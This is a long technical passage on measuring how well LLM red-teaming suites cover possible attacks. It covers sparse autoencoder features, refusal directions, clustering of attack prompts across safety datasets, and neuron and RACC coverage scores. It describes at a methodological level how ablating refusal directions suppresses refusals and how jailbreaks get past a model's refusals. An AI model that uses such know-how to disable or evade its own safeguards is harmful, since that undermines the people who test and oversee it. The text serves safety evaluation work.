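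That is reassuring for describing a model's typical behaviour, but less so for red teaming, where the interesting prompts may be rare. None of these studies measured the stability of attack-specific features.

More training data helps, but good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. For an older design, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts. Even very long training may not stabilize every feature. In the main setup of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 8% were still unstable after 10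 billion tokens.

A feature with a readable label may not reflect anything the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, and the features could still score well on automatic tests of readability. Hardly any of those features reappeared across training runs, so an analyst can train several autoencoders and count only the features that recur. The same researchers also built new autoencoders from recurring features, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

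A stable feature can still miss prompts it should catch. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took texts that activated a feature, asked a language model to write similar ones, and measured how often the feature fired on those. On average, features fired on 92–94% of the similar texts in autoencoders with 65,000 features, but on 85–87% in those with a million. Of 1,347 features that scored well on readability in one large autoencoder, 82 fired on half or fewer of the similar texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts weren't the cause, since human judges called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. The study excluded rare features, which may be the ones a red team cares about most.

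A feature that often fails to fire on prompts about its concept can create false gaps in measured coverage. Suppose a suite has three prompts about a concept and the misses are independent. A feature that fires on 86% of such prompts misses all three about 0.3% of the time, while one that fires on 20% misses all three 51% of the time. When all three are missed, the analyst would report a region as untested even though the suite had tested it.

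The opposite error occurs when a feature fires on unrelated material. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) show a Gemma feature that fires on both "Gaelic festivals" and "extensive spectroscopic coverage". They also find that the scale of feature values differs between model families, so an activation threshold chosen on one model may be wrong for another. Joad and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label a feature from its top examples. It answered "Harmful content requests" when the examples came from their combined data, but gave a label about unsupported media when they came from a dataset of requests beyond the model's abilities.

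In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that features with the largest share of total activation tend to be less interpretable and more redundant. The ten most frequent features, out of thousands, accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. Distances based on raw feature values would therefore give extra weight to less informative features. Recording only whether each feature fires, and dropping those that fire on nearly every prompt, reduces the problem.

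### The geometry of refusal

If different kinds of harmful prompt occupy different regions of activation space, clustering activations should recover those kinds. Hildebrandt and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts separated in all six models. The evidence for sub-clusters within each group is weaker. They describe sub-clusters of harmful prompts in the larger Qwen2 model and of harmless prompts in Bloom, but both come from plots made with UMAP, a method that reduces data to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together and can exaggerate gaps. They didn't test whether the model failed differently in each sub-cluster. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so writing style could explain some of the separation between them.

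An informal forum study used text embeddings to group 1,271 harmful prompts from five public datasets into 74 topics, then computed a refusal direction for each topic in Qwen3 models. The directions had cosine similarities near 0.3. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the topic directions have much in common but are clearly different. However, the topics averaged about 17 prompts, and noise from such small samples lowers the similarity.

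In the most careful comparison, Joad and colleagues computed directions for eleven categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six categories concern harmful or inappropriate content, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The others cover requests that are incomplete or unanswerable, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests refused by mistake. In Gemma, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4–0.6. The differences among the six content categories matter most to a red team, and there the similarities were higher, from 0.51 to 0.92.

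Topic doesn't seem to explain the geometry, since each category drew on many subjects and most subjects appeared in many categories. Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but change the likely reason for refusing, then rebuilt the directions. For harmful prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing those limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings had no such effect, so the experiment only partly separates topic from reason.

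They then tested whether the directions have different effects. Steering means adding a direction r to the activations while the model writes:

x′ = x + αr

At high strength, all eleven directions made Gemma refuse almost everything, including at least 88% of harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model lacks a body.

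Sparse features suggest that this is because the categories share a core of refusal features, with a tail of others specific to a style or domain. The size of the core is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. At one layer it reports 878 features common to all eleven lists of 1,000, but its table of pairs includes two lists that share only 787.

### Separate clusters can be one failure

These results weaken the inference from the geometry of representations to the model's behaviour. Two clusters of attack prompts can be well separated because they involve different subjects or reasons for refusing, even though the model's refusal depends on the same mechanism in both. One weakness in that mechanism would then let attacks from both clusters succeed. A red team that counted clusters would report two failures, while the same-fix rule would count one.

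The steering result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because steering hard enough in almost any refusal direction makes a model refuse everything, which hides differences between directions. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts depending on the direction, and between 56% and 82% among the six content categories.

More importantly, attackers try to prevent refusal, and steering towards refusal doesn't test that. Joad and colleagues also removed directions from the activations, and found differences between the categories. In Gemma, removing a direction learned from one category usually didn't stop the model refusing prompts from the full mix of categories, while removing a direction learned from varied prompts suppressed far more refusals. The results for Qwen were more mixed, and a few single-category directions had a broad effect when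 removed. An attack that defeats refusal in one cluster may well fail in another, so the clusters would still be worth testing separately.

An analyst can decide whether to merge two clusters with a small experiment, applying the same attack techniques to prompts from both and comparing the success rates. The geometry of the clusters isn't enough to decide this. If role-play works 40% of the time in one cluster and 5% in the other, and translation has the opposite pattern, the clusters differ in a way that matters. If the rates match for every technique, there is a good case for merging them.

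### Which representation to use

The argument for using internal representations is that they show which prompts the target model distinguishes. An embedding model can place two prompts close together even though the target refuses one and answers the other, and a coverage score based on those embeddings would treat the second prompt as redundant. Activations can also show that the target processes an encoded request much like its plain version.

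Embeddings work on closed models and represent the prompts in the same space whichever model is tested, so an analyst can check whether two models fail in the same cluster or whether a new version has fixed an old weakness. Activations don't allow these comparisons directly, because each model has its own activation space, and further training can change that space even when the architecture stays the same.

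For most red teams, an embedding is the better basis for the main coverage score because others can reproduce it. If the model's weights are available, its activations provide a useful second view. Prompts that are close together in one representation but far apart in the other are good candidates for manual review.

| Representation | Needs | Close prompts share | Main risk | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
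| Text embedding | Prompt text only | Meaning, mostly topic | Long scripts and encodings hide the request | Closed models; comparing models or versions |
| Raw activation | Model weights; a chosen layer and position | The target's internal state | Format and length dominate the distances | Finding distinctions that embeddings miss |
| Safety projection | Weights and labelled prompts | Position along known harm or refusal directions | New attacks may lie off those directions | Ignoring harmless variety |
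| Sparse features | Weights and a trained autoencoder | Active features, often readable | Unstable, insensitive or mislabelled features | Explaining what a gap contains |

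## Clustering the prompts and finding gaps in existing datasets

With a vector for every prompt, an analyst can pool several datasets, cluster the pool and look for clusters that contain no prompts from a given dataset. But the clusters also depend on the algorithm, its settings and the mix of prompts, so some apparent gaps come from the method.

### K-means and HDBSCAN

Suppose that a representation has only one dimension and that seven prompts lie at 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11 and 30. They look like two groups and an outlier. K-means is designed to minimise the sum of squared distances between prompts and their centroids. With two clusters, the smallest sum comes from giving the outlier its own cluster and merging the two groups into the other, which hides the difference between them.

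HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, looks for regions where prompts are close together with emptier space around them. It starts by computing each prompt's core distance, which is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour and is large for isolated prompts. It then replaces the distance between prompts a and b with

d*(a, b) = max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

The algorithm joins prompts in order of increasing d*, which produces a tree of nested groups. It keeps the groups that have at least a set minimum number of members and stay intact over a wide range of distances, and leaves all other prompts unassigned. With a minimum of three members, HDBSCAN finds the two groups in the example and leaves the prompt at 30 unassigned.

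Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN leaves prompts that resemble no others unassigned, so they don't count towards coverage. These prompts can make up a large share of a dataset. The analyst should report that share and read some of the unassigned prompts, because they may well include an unusual attack.

### Choosing the number of clusters

HDBSCAN finds the number of clusters itself, although the minimum cluster size affects the result. With k-means, the analyst has to choose the number. One way to do this is the elbow method, which involves plotting the sum of squared distances for each number of clusters and finding the point where it stops falling quickly. In the example, the lowest sums for one to four clusters are 594, 100, 4 and 2.5, so the elbow is at three.

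Another approach is to compare silhouette scores. For each prompt, let a be the mean distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b the mean distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. The prompt's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With three clusters, the prompt at 3 has a = (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and b = (6 + 7 + 8)/3 = 7, so s = 5.5/7 = 0.79. A prompt alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The average over all seven prompts is 0.71 with three clusters and 0.66 with two, so three clusters are also better by silhouette score.

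Scores run from −1 to 1, and *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle, 2020) gives 0.5 as the traditional threshold for calling data clustered. In the paper's simulations, 20 to 30 data points per group were enough to detect well-separated groups of similar size. A group with only 10% of the data had to be further from the rest before k-means or HDBSCAN detected it reliably. This is a problem for red teams because rare kinds of attack form small groups.

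The Hopkins statistic tests whether the data cluster. It compares the distances from random locations to the nearest data point with the distances between neighbouring data points. Its value is about 0.5 for randomly spread data and near 1 for strongly clustered data. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports values above 0.6 for every benchmark it examined, including parts of HarmBench and of Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. But near-duplicates also raise the statistic, so a high value doesn't show that the clusters are different kinds of attack.

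### Reducing the dimensions first

A text embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and with so many, the distances between pairs of points tend to become similar. Analysts therefore often compress the embeddings before clustering. UMAP and an older method, t-SNE, keep neighbouring points together but preserve much less about how far apart the groups are.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data that hardly cluster, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the possible plots unchanged. Suppose each prompt is at distance 1 from every prompt in its own group and 3 from every prompt in the other group, for a silhouette of 0.67. If 99 is added to every squared distance, the distances become 10 and about 10.4. The silhouette falls to 0.04, but t-SNE can draw the same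 plot. Bergam and colleagues also found that distant outliers often end up inside a cluster in the plot, which could hide a red team's most unusual prompts.

The proof doesn't cover UMAP, but UMAP's clustering guide warns that it can create "false tears in clusters" and so produce more clusters than the data contain. In an extreme case, *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) applied UMAP before clustering activations from a network that processes radio signals, and found 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, it found 139 clusters, which were easier to interpret but included fewer of the samples.

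Compression can also reveal real groups. In simulations by Dalmaijer and colleagues, HDBSCAN recovered the true groups well only after UMAP, and none of the uncompressed datasets reached a silhouette score of 0.5, although all of them contained groups. They found no false positives in data without groups but ran that test without UMAP, so it doesn't show whether UMAP produces false clusters.

UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls k-means "a poor choice" for clustering UMAP output because the groups are often not round. It describes a typical pipeline that reduces the vectors to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis and to 10–20 with UMAP, then applies HDBSCAN. *PsychoSafe* (2026) used UMAP and HDBSCAN to group the risk categories of many safety datasets. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) develops the more cautious option of clustering first and using the projection only for display.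 Separate clusters can still overlap in the picture, so the analyst should count gaps from the cluster assignments and not by eye.

### Earlier maps of attacks

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic made an early map of this kind in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. They ran each conversation through a 52-billion-parameter model, averaged the activations at layer 48 over all tokens, and projected the results to two dimensions with UMAP. Then they labelled the visible groups by hand, without a clustering algorithm.

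The map showed small groups of attacks about animal abuse and subtle misinformation, and a group of 916 attempts to obtain personal information. But the activations came from whole conversations, including the model's replies, so an attack's position partly reflects how the model answered. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some filled in the same template repeatedly, so a dense region could reflect one prolific worker's habits.

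Ganguli and colleagues also knew of gaps that the map could not show, because it covers only attacks that someone contributed. The dataset contained no attacks on the model's ability to write code, although the model's training data included Python. It also lacked the role-play attacks that had succeeded in the researchers' own informal tests.

A year later, Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023) mapped AttaQ, a dataset of attack questions from three sources, in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*. The questions taken from Anthropic's collection were spread widely but thinly. Those that a language model generated from general concerns formed tight clusters, some near the edges. The model also generated questions from a Wikipedia list of 94 crimes. These filled the centre but, because the list covered only crimes, missed topics at the edges that may be inappropriate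 without being criminal, such as hiding an affair.

They then searched for vulnerable regions, where attacks are similar in meaning and also tend to succeed. One simple approach, clustering all the attacks and picking the clusters with the most harmful responses, can miss a small vulnerable region inside a larger cluster. Another, removing the failed attacks before clustering, can make a region appear vulnerable even if most attacks there failed.

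Their preferred method starts with each attack in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest pair of clusters, A and B, provided that the harmfulness of the responses stays consistent:

(|A| + |B|) Var(A ∪ B) − |A| Var(A) − |B| Var(B) < 0.01

Here |A| is the number of attacks in A and Var(A) is the variance of their harmlessness scores. Clusters with fewer than ten attacks count as outliers.

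To compare the methods, Kour and colleagues measured how well the clusters matched their seven harm labels. They used the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of prompts that two groupings both put together or both keep apart, and corrects for chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The preferred method matched the labels best on four of five models, with scores of 0.16 to 0.33 across all five. But its silhouette scores were only 0.13 to 0.23, while clustering by meaning alone scored 0.28. They would have rejected the method that worked best for their purpose if they had chosen by silhouette score.

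### Five safety datasets on one map

In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues used clustering to look for gaps across five datasets. They removed prompts of extreme length and required a sample of 1,635 prompts from each dataset, or 8,175 in total. This allows for up to 15 clusters with 109 prompts per dataset in each, well above the 20 to 30 that Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend.

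They compared two embedding models (MiniLM and MPNet), two projection methods and two distance measures. MiniLM with UMAP and straight-line distance had one of the highest silhouette scores, 0.470 ± 0.024, and was the fastest of the configurations with similar scores. They projected the embeddings to two dimensions and clustered the result with k-means. The elbow method suggested five clusters, while the silhouette method suggested six, with a score of 0.455 in that comparison. They chose six, partly because they expected more clusters based on the harm taxonomy of one dataset, AEGIS 2.0.

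To name the clusters, the researchers gave GPT-4 four prompts from each and asked it to choose from the AEGIS categories. The paper lists five names: hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. The sixth may be controlled substances, which the paper mentions elsewhere.

| Dataset | Median prompt length | Where the paper finds it dense |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 55–136 characters | No region singled out |
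| BeaverTails | 55–136 characters | No region singled out |
| AILuminate | 55–136 characters | No region singled out |
| GretelAI | Over 700 characters | Privacy |
| WildGuardMix | Over 700 characters | Suicide and self-harm |

The main gap Bennion and colleagues report is that GretelAI has far fewer prompts about suicide than about privacy. They infer this from the density of points on the map. They don't report how many prompts each dataset has in each cluster, so readers can't calculate a coverage score.

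### Does the separation hold up?

Bennion and colleagues describe the clusters as clearly separated, but their silhouette score of 0.470 is below the traditional threshold of 0.5. They used silhouette scores to compare projections, so they presumably computed them in two dimensions, where UMAP may have widened the distances between groups. Picking the best of several configurations also tends to inflate the score. A silhouette score computed on the original 384-dimensional embeddings would be more informative, though a low value wouldn't rule out real groups.

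The evidence for exactly six harm categories is also weak. The two methods gave different numbers of categories, and the choice of six relied partly on the AEGIS taxonomy. The cluster names came from the same taxonomy, so their resemblance to its categories isn't independent confirmation. GPT-4 could have answered "Other" but never did.

Prompt length is a more serious problem. The only two datasets the paper singles out are the two with long prompts, so the map might partly separate detailed scenarios from short questions. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that length could explain some of the differences, but they don't repeat the clustering with length held constant. Length can't be the whole explanation, because GretelAI and WildGuardMix are dense in different places. But their writing styles may also differ, and a privacy cluster could result as much from GretelAI's style as from its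 subject.

The map suggests which gaps to look for. Anyone who plans to rely on GretelAI should count the suicide prompts in it, which takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on UMAP.

### More successes, more clusters

Cluster counts also depend on how much data there is, as in the earlier example from *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, where an aggressive attacker setting gave more clusters than a cautious one. The paper clustered the harmful requests behind the successful attacks using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15.

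| Setting | Successful attacks | Unique requests | Average similarity of requests | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.152 | 14 |
| Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.240 | 24 |

The aggressive setting produced more clusters from fewer and more similar requests. With the minimum cluster size fixed at 15, a theme needed about 1% of the successes to form a cluster under the cautious setting, but only 0.33% under the aggressive one. The paper attributes the extra clusters to the larger number of successes, which suggests that repeated requests stayed in the data. In that case, an isolated request that succeeded 15 times with different attack techniques could form its own cluster.

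For a fair comparison, the analyst can remove duplicates and then draw equal numbers of requests from each collection. Here that would mean all 1,052 unique requests from the aggressive setting and a random 1,052 from the cautious one. Repeating the draw 100 times with the same HDBSCAN settings would give a range of cluster counts, though that range would still depend on the HDBSCAN settings. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), which uses clusters to assess benchmarks, lists the similarity measure, clustering procedure and number of clusters among its limitations.

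Unequal dataset sizes can also create false gaps. If a cluster contains 2% of the pool, a random sample of 100 prompts will miss it about 13% of the time, while a sample of 1,635 will almost never miss it. A large dataset also pulls k-means centroids towards its own prompts. Sampling the same number of prompts from each dataset fixes both problems but leaves out some of the larger dataset's rare prompts. Before reporting a gap, the analyst should assign the left-out prompts to the clusters and check that the gap remains.

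### Checking the clusters

UMAP and k-means both involve random choices, so an analyst should run the whole pipeline with perhaps 20 seeds. A gap that appears in 19 of the runs is worth investigating, but 8 is probably too few. The adjusted Rand index between runs measures how stable the clusters are as a whole.

A bootstrap tests whether the clusters stay similar when the data changes. The analyst draws prompts from the pool with replacement, clusters the new sample, and measures agreement on the prompts that appear in both samples. Bennion and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of their silhouette score. That shows the score is stable but not that the clusters are, because two samples can have the same score and quite different clusters.

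Another option is to scramble the data and see whether the silhouette score falls. *FailureScope* (2026), which groups tasks by which models fail them, did this 1,000 times and found that its real score was far outside the range of scrambled scores. But it kept the original cluster labels each time, and since those labels fitted the original data, they would almost certainly fit scrambled data worse. A stricter test would rerun UMAP and HDBSCAN on each scrambled dataset, because they might find convincing clusters there too.

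The analyst should also repeat the clustering with a second embedding model and check whether the same datasets have gaps on the same topics. A similar silhouette score isn't enough, because the second model might still group the prompts differently.

To control for length, the analyst can compare only prompts of similar length, if the datasets overlap enough in length. The analyst can also have a language model reduce each prompt to a one-sentence request, then cluster the requests. If a gap disappears, prompt length or format probably caused it. But the one-sentence requests also leave out the attack technique, so clustering them can only check gaps in topic.

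Language and source can dominate the clusters in the same way. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) shows that clustering summaries of US congressional bills together with senators' tweets can produce clusters dominated by one source, even when both sources discuss the same issue. Linear erasure, which removes the directions in the embedding that predict the source, made the clusters more balanced, and they still made sense as topics. This method needs a source label for every document. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) studies removal without labels and assesses the loss of meaning separately from whether the removal works.

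Erasing the source dataset from the representations could hide the gaps the analyst wants to find, because if only one dataset has privacy prompts, the directions that identify that dataset also carry information about privacy. It would be safer to learn the source directions from a topic that all the datasets cover well, and then remove those directions from every prompt's representation. Erasing language carries a similar risk if some topics appear in only one language.

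Finally, people should read a random sample from each cluster. If all 20 prompts in a sample fit the cluster's name, the share of the cluster that doesn't fit is probably below 14%. If the sample has only four prompts, as GPT-4 was given in the study by Bennion and colleagues, as many as 53% of the cluster might not fit even when all four do.

### Reading an empty cluster

A dataset may have no prompts in a cluster that passes these checks either because it lacks the topic or because its prompts are written in a different style. Suppose dataset Y has only short questions and no prompts in a self-harm cluster, which consists mostly of long scenarios from dataset X. The analyst can search Y for self-harm and write ten short questions on the subject in Y's usual style. If the search finds nothing and the new questions fall in the self-harm cluster, Y lacks the topic. If the new questions fall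 elsewhere, the cluster reflects the style of X, and the absence of Y's prompts from it doesn't show that Y lacks the topic.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | Reviewers find no plausible misuse in the cluster | Drop the cluster from the coverage score |
| Outside the dataset's scope | The documentation excludes the topic | Report the exclusion and use another dataset |
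| Real omission | A search finds nothing, and new prompts on the topic fall in the cluster | Write and run tests |
| Artefact | Prompts on the topic exist but fall in other clusters | Change the representation or merge the clusters |

Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed don't state which risks they leave out, so documentation often can't show whether a missing topic was excluded on purpose. In that case, the safest approach is to treat a missing harmful topic as an omission, because the model is untested on it whatever the dataset's designers intended.

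### Harmless look-alikes

Harmless look-alikes in refusal datasets can hide gaps. *The Safety Operator* (2026), for example, adds 200 pairs in which the harmless prompt shares the harmful one's subject and key nouns. Text embeddings tend to put both prompts in the same cluster. If the analyst counts every prompt, a cluster with 40 harmless prompts and no attacks will look covered, even though nobody has tested whether the model refuses harmful requests there.

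The analyst should label each prompt as an attack or a harmless look-alike before counting, then calculate a separate coverage score for each type. A cluster with attacks but no look-alikes is also a gap, because the tests there can't reveal needless refusals.

Topic clusters are less useful for finding gaps among the look-alikes. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates 18 types of look-alike, including figures of speech, historical discussion and questions from professionals. Prompts of different types can share a topic, so the analyst needs to count them by type as well. The paper also removes near-duplicates, prompts that a classifier judges to be truly harmful, and prompts for which the target model didn't give a verified helpful answer. The last filter makes sense for training data, but in a test suite it would remove the harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses, which the test is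 meant to find.

In the training set of *Reflex-Guard* (2026), all 13,000 harmful prompts come from Anthropic's red-teaming collection and all 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Clusters that separate the two groups might therefore reflect only the difference between crowdworkers' attacks and ordinary instructions. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts from a single source are a better test of whether a representation can distinguish the two.

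## Scoring coverage with safety directions and clusters

A coverage score needs a fixed list of regions. The earliest scores for neural networks used the neurons as the list. A more recent method uses a few dozen directions in activation space, taken from a small set of harmful prompts.

### Neuron coverage

Written as a formula, neuron coverage is

neuron coverage = |{n : aₙ(x) ≥ t for some x in T}| / N

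Here aₙ(x) is the output of neuron n on prompt x, t is a threshold, T is the test suite and N is the number of neurons. Suppose two prompts give three neurons the outputs (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.6, 0.3). At a threshold of 0.5, coverage is 2/3. A third prompt with outputs (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) does not raise coverage.

Ren and colleagues treat this as one case of a general formula:

coverage = Σ φ(u, T) / |U|

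U is a set of units, such as single neurons or whole layers, and φ measures how well the suite covers unit u. Multisection coverage, for example, divides the range of a neuron's outputs on the training data into k intervals, and φ is the share of those intervals that the suite reaches. Boundary coverage checks whether the suite pushes the neuron's output outside that range.

In their 2024 study of jailbreak attacks, Zhou and colleagues ruled out both of these criteria because finding every neuron's range would require running a language model on all its training data. They tested five other criteria on four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. Starting from 1,500 ordinary questions, they added 500 prompts and measured how much each score grew. In one suite, the added prompts were paraphrases of the original questions, so a good score would barely change. In another,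 they were jailbreak attacks. The figures below are averages over the four models, measured in the attention layers at the last token of the prompt.

| Criterion | What it measures | Growth with paraphrases | Growth with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons above a threshold | 3.16% | 15.23% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that are among a layer's ten strongest for some prompt | 7.50% | 17.37% |
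| Top-k neuron patterns | Distinct patterns of the strongest neuron in each layer | 33.02% | 32.99% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | Clusters of layer outputs, separated by a set distance | 24.09% | 45.88% |
| Neural coverage | Variance and covariance of neuron outputs | 2.77% | 44.03% |

Adding 500 prompts to a suite of 1,500 makes it 33.3% larger, and the number of top-k patterns grew by almost exactly that much in both cases. On Llama 2, the original 1,500 questions had already produced 1,500 patterns, so the criterion was just counting prompts. TensorFuzz coverage, which counts clusters without a fixed list of them, also grew by 24% when the added prompts were only paraphrases.

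Zhou and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage work best, because they respond more to attacks than to paraphrases and behave similarly on all four models. But unlike paraphrases, attacks are new to the suite and try to make the model misbehave. The study has no suite with 500 new ordinary questions, so it can't separate these effects. Neuron coverage also grew by 8% and 24% on two models without safety training, which have little refusal behaviour for an attack to defeat. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attacks' unusual templates may partly explain this. In the MLP layers, attacks raised neuron coverage by only 2.96%.

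Ren and colleagues' comparison with harmless noise, described earlier, fills this gap for ordinary errors. On models with the same general design as Llama 2, noise raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and error-causing inputs raised it by 22.1.

Their results show two other weaknesses. First, the score can saturate. On the language model BERT, 5,000 inputs activated every neuron at a threshold of 0.25, so no further test could raise the score, while at 0.75 they activated 83%. Second, neural coverage can fall as a suite grows, which coverage in the usual sense can't do. On Llama 2, the score fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177 after Ren and colleagues added error-causing inputs, because inputs close to the average reduce the variance.

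### How RACC builds its reference set

In *RACA*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want a score that grows little when a test suite gains paraphrases or harmless prompts, and a lot when it gains successful jailbreaks. The current version of the paper calls the method RACC.

The analyst starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts as a reference. Wei and colleagues take these prompts from the same benchmark as the test suites and prioritize those that get past the model's refusals.

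The next step is to run these prompts through the target model and record their activations at layers 15 to 18 of 32. At each layer, principal component analysis finds the 64 directions along which the calibration prompts vary most. Every prompt then gets 64 projections,

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's activation, μ is the average activation of the calibration set and vⱼ is direction j. Together the projections form a short vector, f(x). K-means groups the calibration prompts' vectors into 32 clusters, and the centroids stay fixed from then on. The analyst scores each test suite against these directions and centroids at all four layers and averages the results.

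These directions differ from the usual safety direction, which runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. The calibration set contains no harmless prompts, so its principal components can only describe how harmful prompts differ from one another. Those differences may well be mostly about topic. A list of 64 directions is also long for 100 prompts, which span at most 99 dimensions once centred, so some of the directions probably reflect the wording of one or two prompts.

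### The six criteria

Three of the criteria look at each direction separately. Safety feature coverage, in which a "feature" is one of the 64 directions, is the share of directions along which some prompt has a projection above a threshold:

SFC = |{j : fⱼ(x) > ε for some x in T}| / 64, with ε = 5

Top-k feature coverage is the share of directions that are among the k strongest for some prompt:

TKFC = |{j : j is in TopK(x) for some x in T}| / 64, with k = 2

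Feature intensity coverage divides the range of each direction into ten bins and averages the share of bins reached:

FIC = (1/64) Σⱼ (bins of direction j that T reaches) / 10

The other three criteria use combinations of directions. Semantic cluster coverage is the share of centroids that are the nearest centroid for some prompt:

SCC = |{m : μₘ is the nearest centroid to f(x) for some x in T}| / 32

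Pairwise concept coverage is the share of pairs of directions along which a single prompt has large projections. With 64 directions there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs:

PCC = |{(i, j) : fᵢ(x) > ε and fⱼ(x) > ε for some x in T}| / 2,016, with ε = 2.5

Cluster boundary coverage is based on prompts that are far from every centroid:

minₘ ‖f(x) − μₘ‖ > δ, with δ = 8

Suppose there are three directions and the suite has two prompts, with projections (6, 3, −4) and (1, 4, 7). Safety feature coverage is 2/3, because only directions 1 and 3 have a projection above 5. Pairwise coverage is also 2/3, because the first prompt covers the pair (1, 2) and the second covers (2, 3).

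Principal component analysis doesn't determine which way a direction points, so one program may return v₃ and another −v₃. Reversing direction 3 in the same example changes the projections to (6, 3, 4) and (1, 4, −7). Safety feature coverage then falls to 1/3 and pairwise coverage rises to 3/3, although the prompts haven't changed. Wei and colleagues describe the projection as a magnitude, which would avoid the problem, but their formulas keep the sign. Anyone reproducing the score has to choose between the magnitude and the signed value, and report which they used.

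The boundary criterion has a similar problem. The text defines it as the proportion of test prompts that are far from every centroid, but the printed formula counts clusters. The formula's condition doesn't depend on the cluster, so a single distant prompt makes all 32 clusters count. The values reported for the sensitivity tests on the model Vicuna are all multiples of 1/128, as a share of 32 clusters averaged over four layers would be. The code therefore probably uses a third definition, counting the clusters that have at least one distant prompt.

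### When a new attack joins an old cluster

RACC needs the boundary criterion as well as cluster coverage. For example, suppose there are two directions, three centroids at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and a suite with prompts at (1, 1), (9, 1) and (30, 20).

| Prompt | Distance to (0, 0) | Distance to (10, 0) | Distance to (0, 10) | Cluster | Beyond 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1 | No |
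| (9, 1) | 9.1 | 1.4 | 12.7 | 2 | No |
| (30, 20) | 36.1 | 28.3 | 31.6 | 2 | Yes |

The prompt at (30, 20) is unlike anything in the calibration set, but its nearest centroid is (10, 0), so it joins cluster 2. Cluster coverage is 2/3 with or without it. The prompt does meet the boundary criterion, because its distance from that centroid is 28.3, which is greater than 8. Boundary coverage is 1/3 whether the analyst counts distant prompts or clusters with a distant prompt, but the printed formula would give 3/3.

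If the team adds a prompt at (40, −20), it will be 41 units from the prompt at (30, 20). The two may be quite different attacks, but both are nearest to (10, 0), so cluster coverage stays at 2/3 and the number of clusters with a distant prompt doesn't change. Because the score can't distinguish between distant prompts in the same cluster, a team that wants to find new kinds of attack should read those prompts or cluster them separately.

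The threshold also affects how unusual a prompt has to be to pass. On Vicuna, with harmful prompts from the SorryBench benchmark, 80% of clusters had a prompt beyond a threshold of 4, 67% had one beyond the default of 8, and 16% had one beyond 16. Passing the default threshold is therefore a weak warning, because most clusters contain a prompt that does.

### Testing RACC on controlled suites

Wei and colleagues tested the criteria on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. Their harmful prompts came from SorryBench, which has over 400 prompts in 44 categories, and the toxic part of ORBench, which has thousands in ten. They started with a plain suite of harmful requests, then added or substituted prompts of one kind. Judging by the counts of neuron patterns for Qwen, the plain suite appears to have had 200 prompts and the additions 50.

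The comparison suite, which Zhou and colleagues lacked, adds the same number of ordinary harmful prompts from the same benchmark. It shows how much coverage grows merely because the suite is larger. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The successful jailbreaks were prompts from the rest of the benchmark that the model didn't refuse.

The table gives the average percentage change over the three models. The RACC figure averages all six criteria, and the neuron figure averages the five criteria that Zhou and colleagues used.

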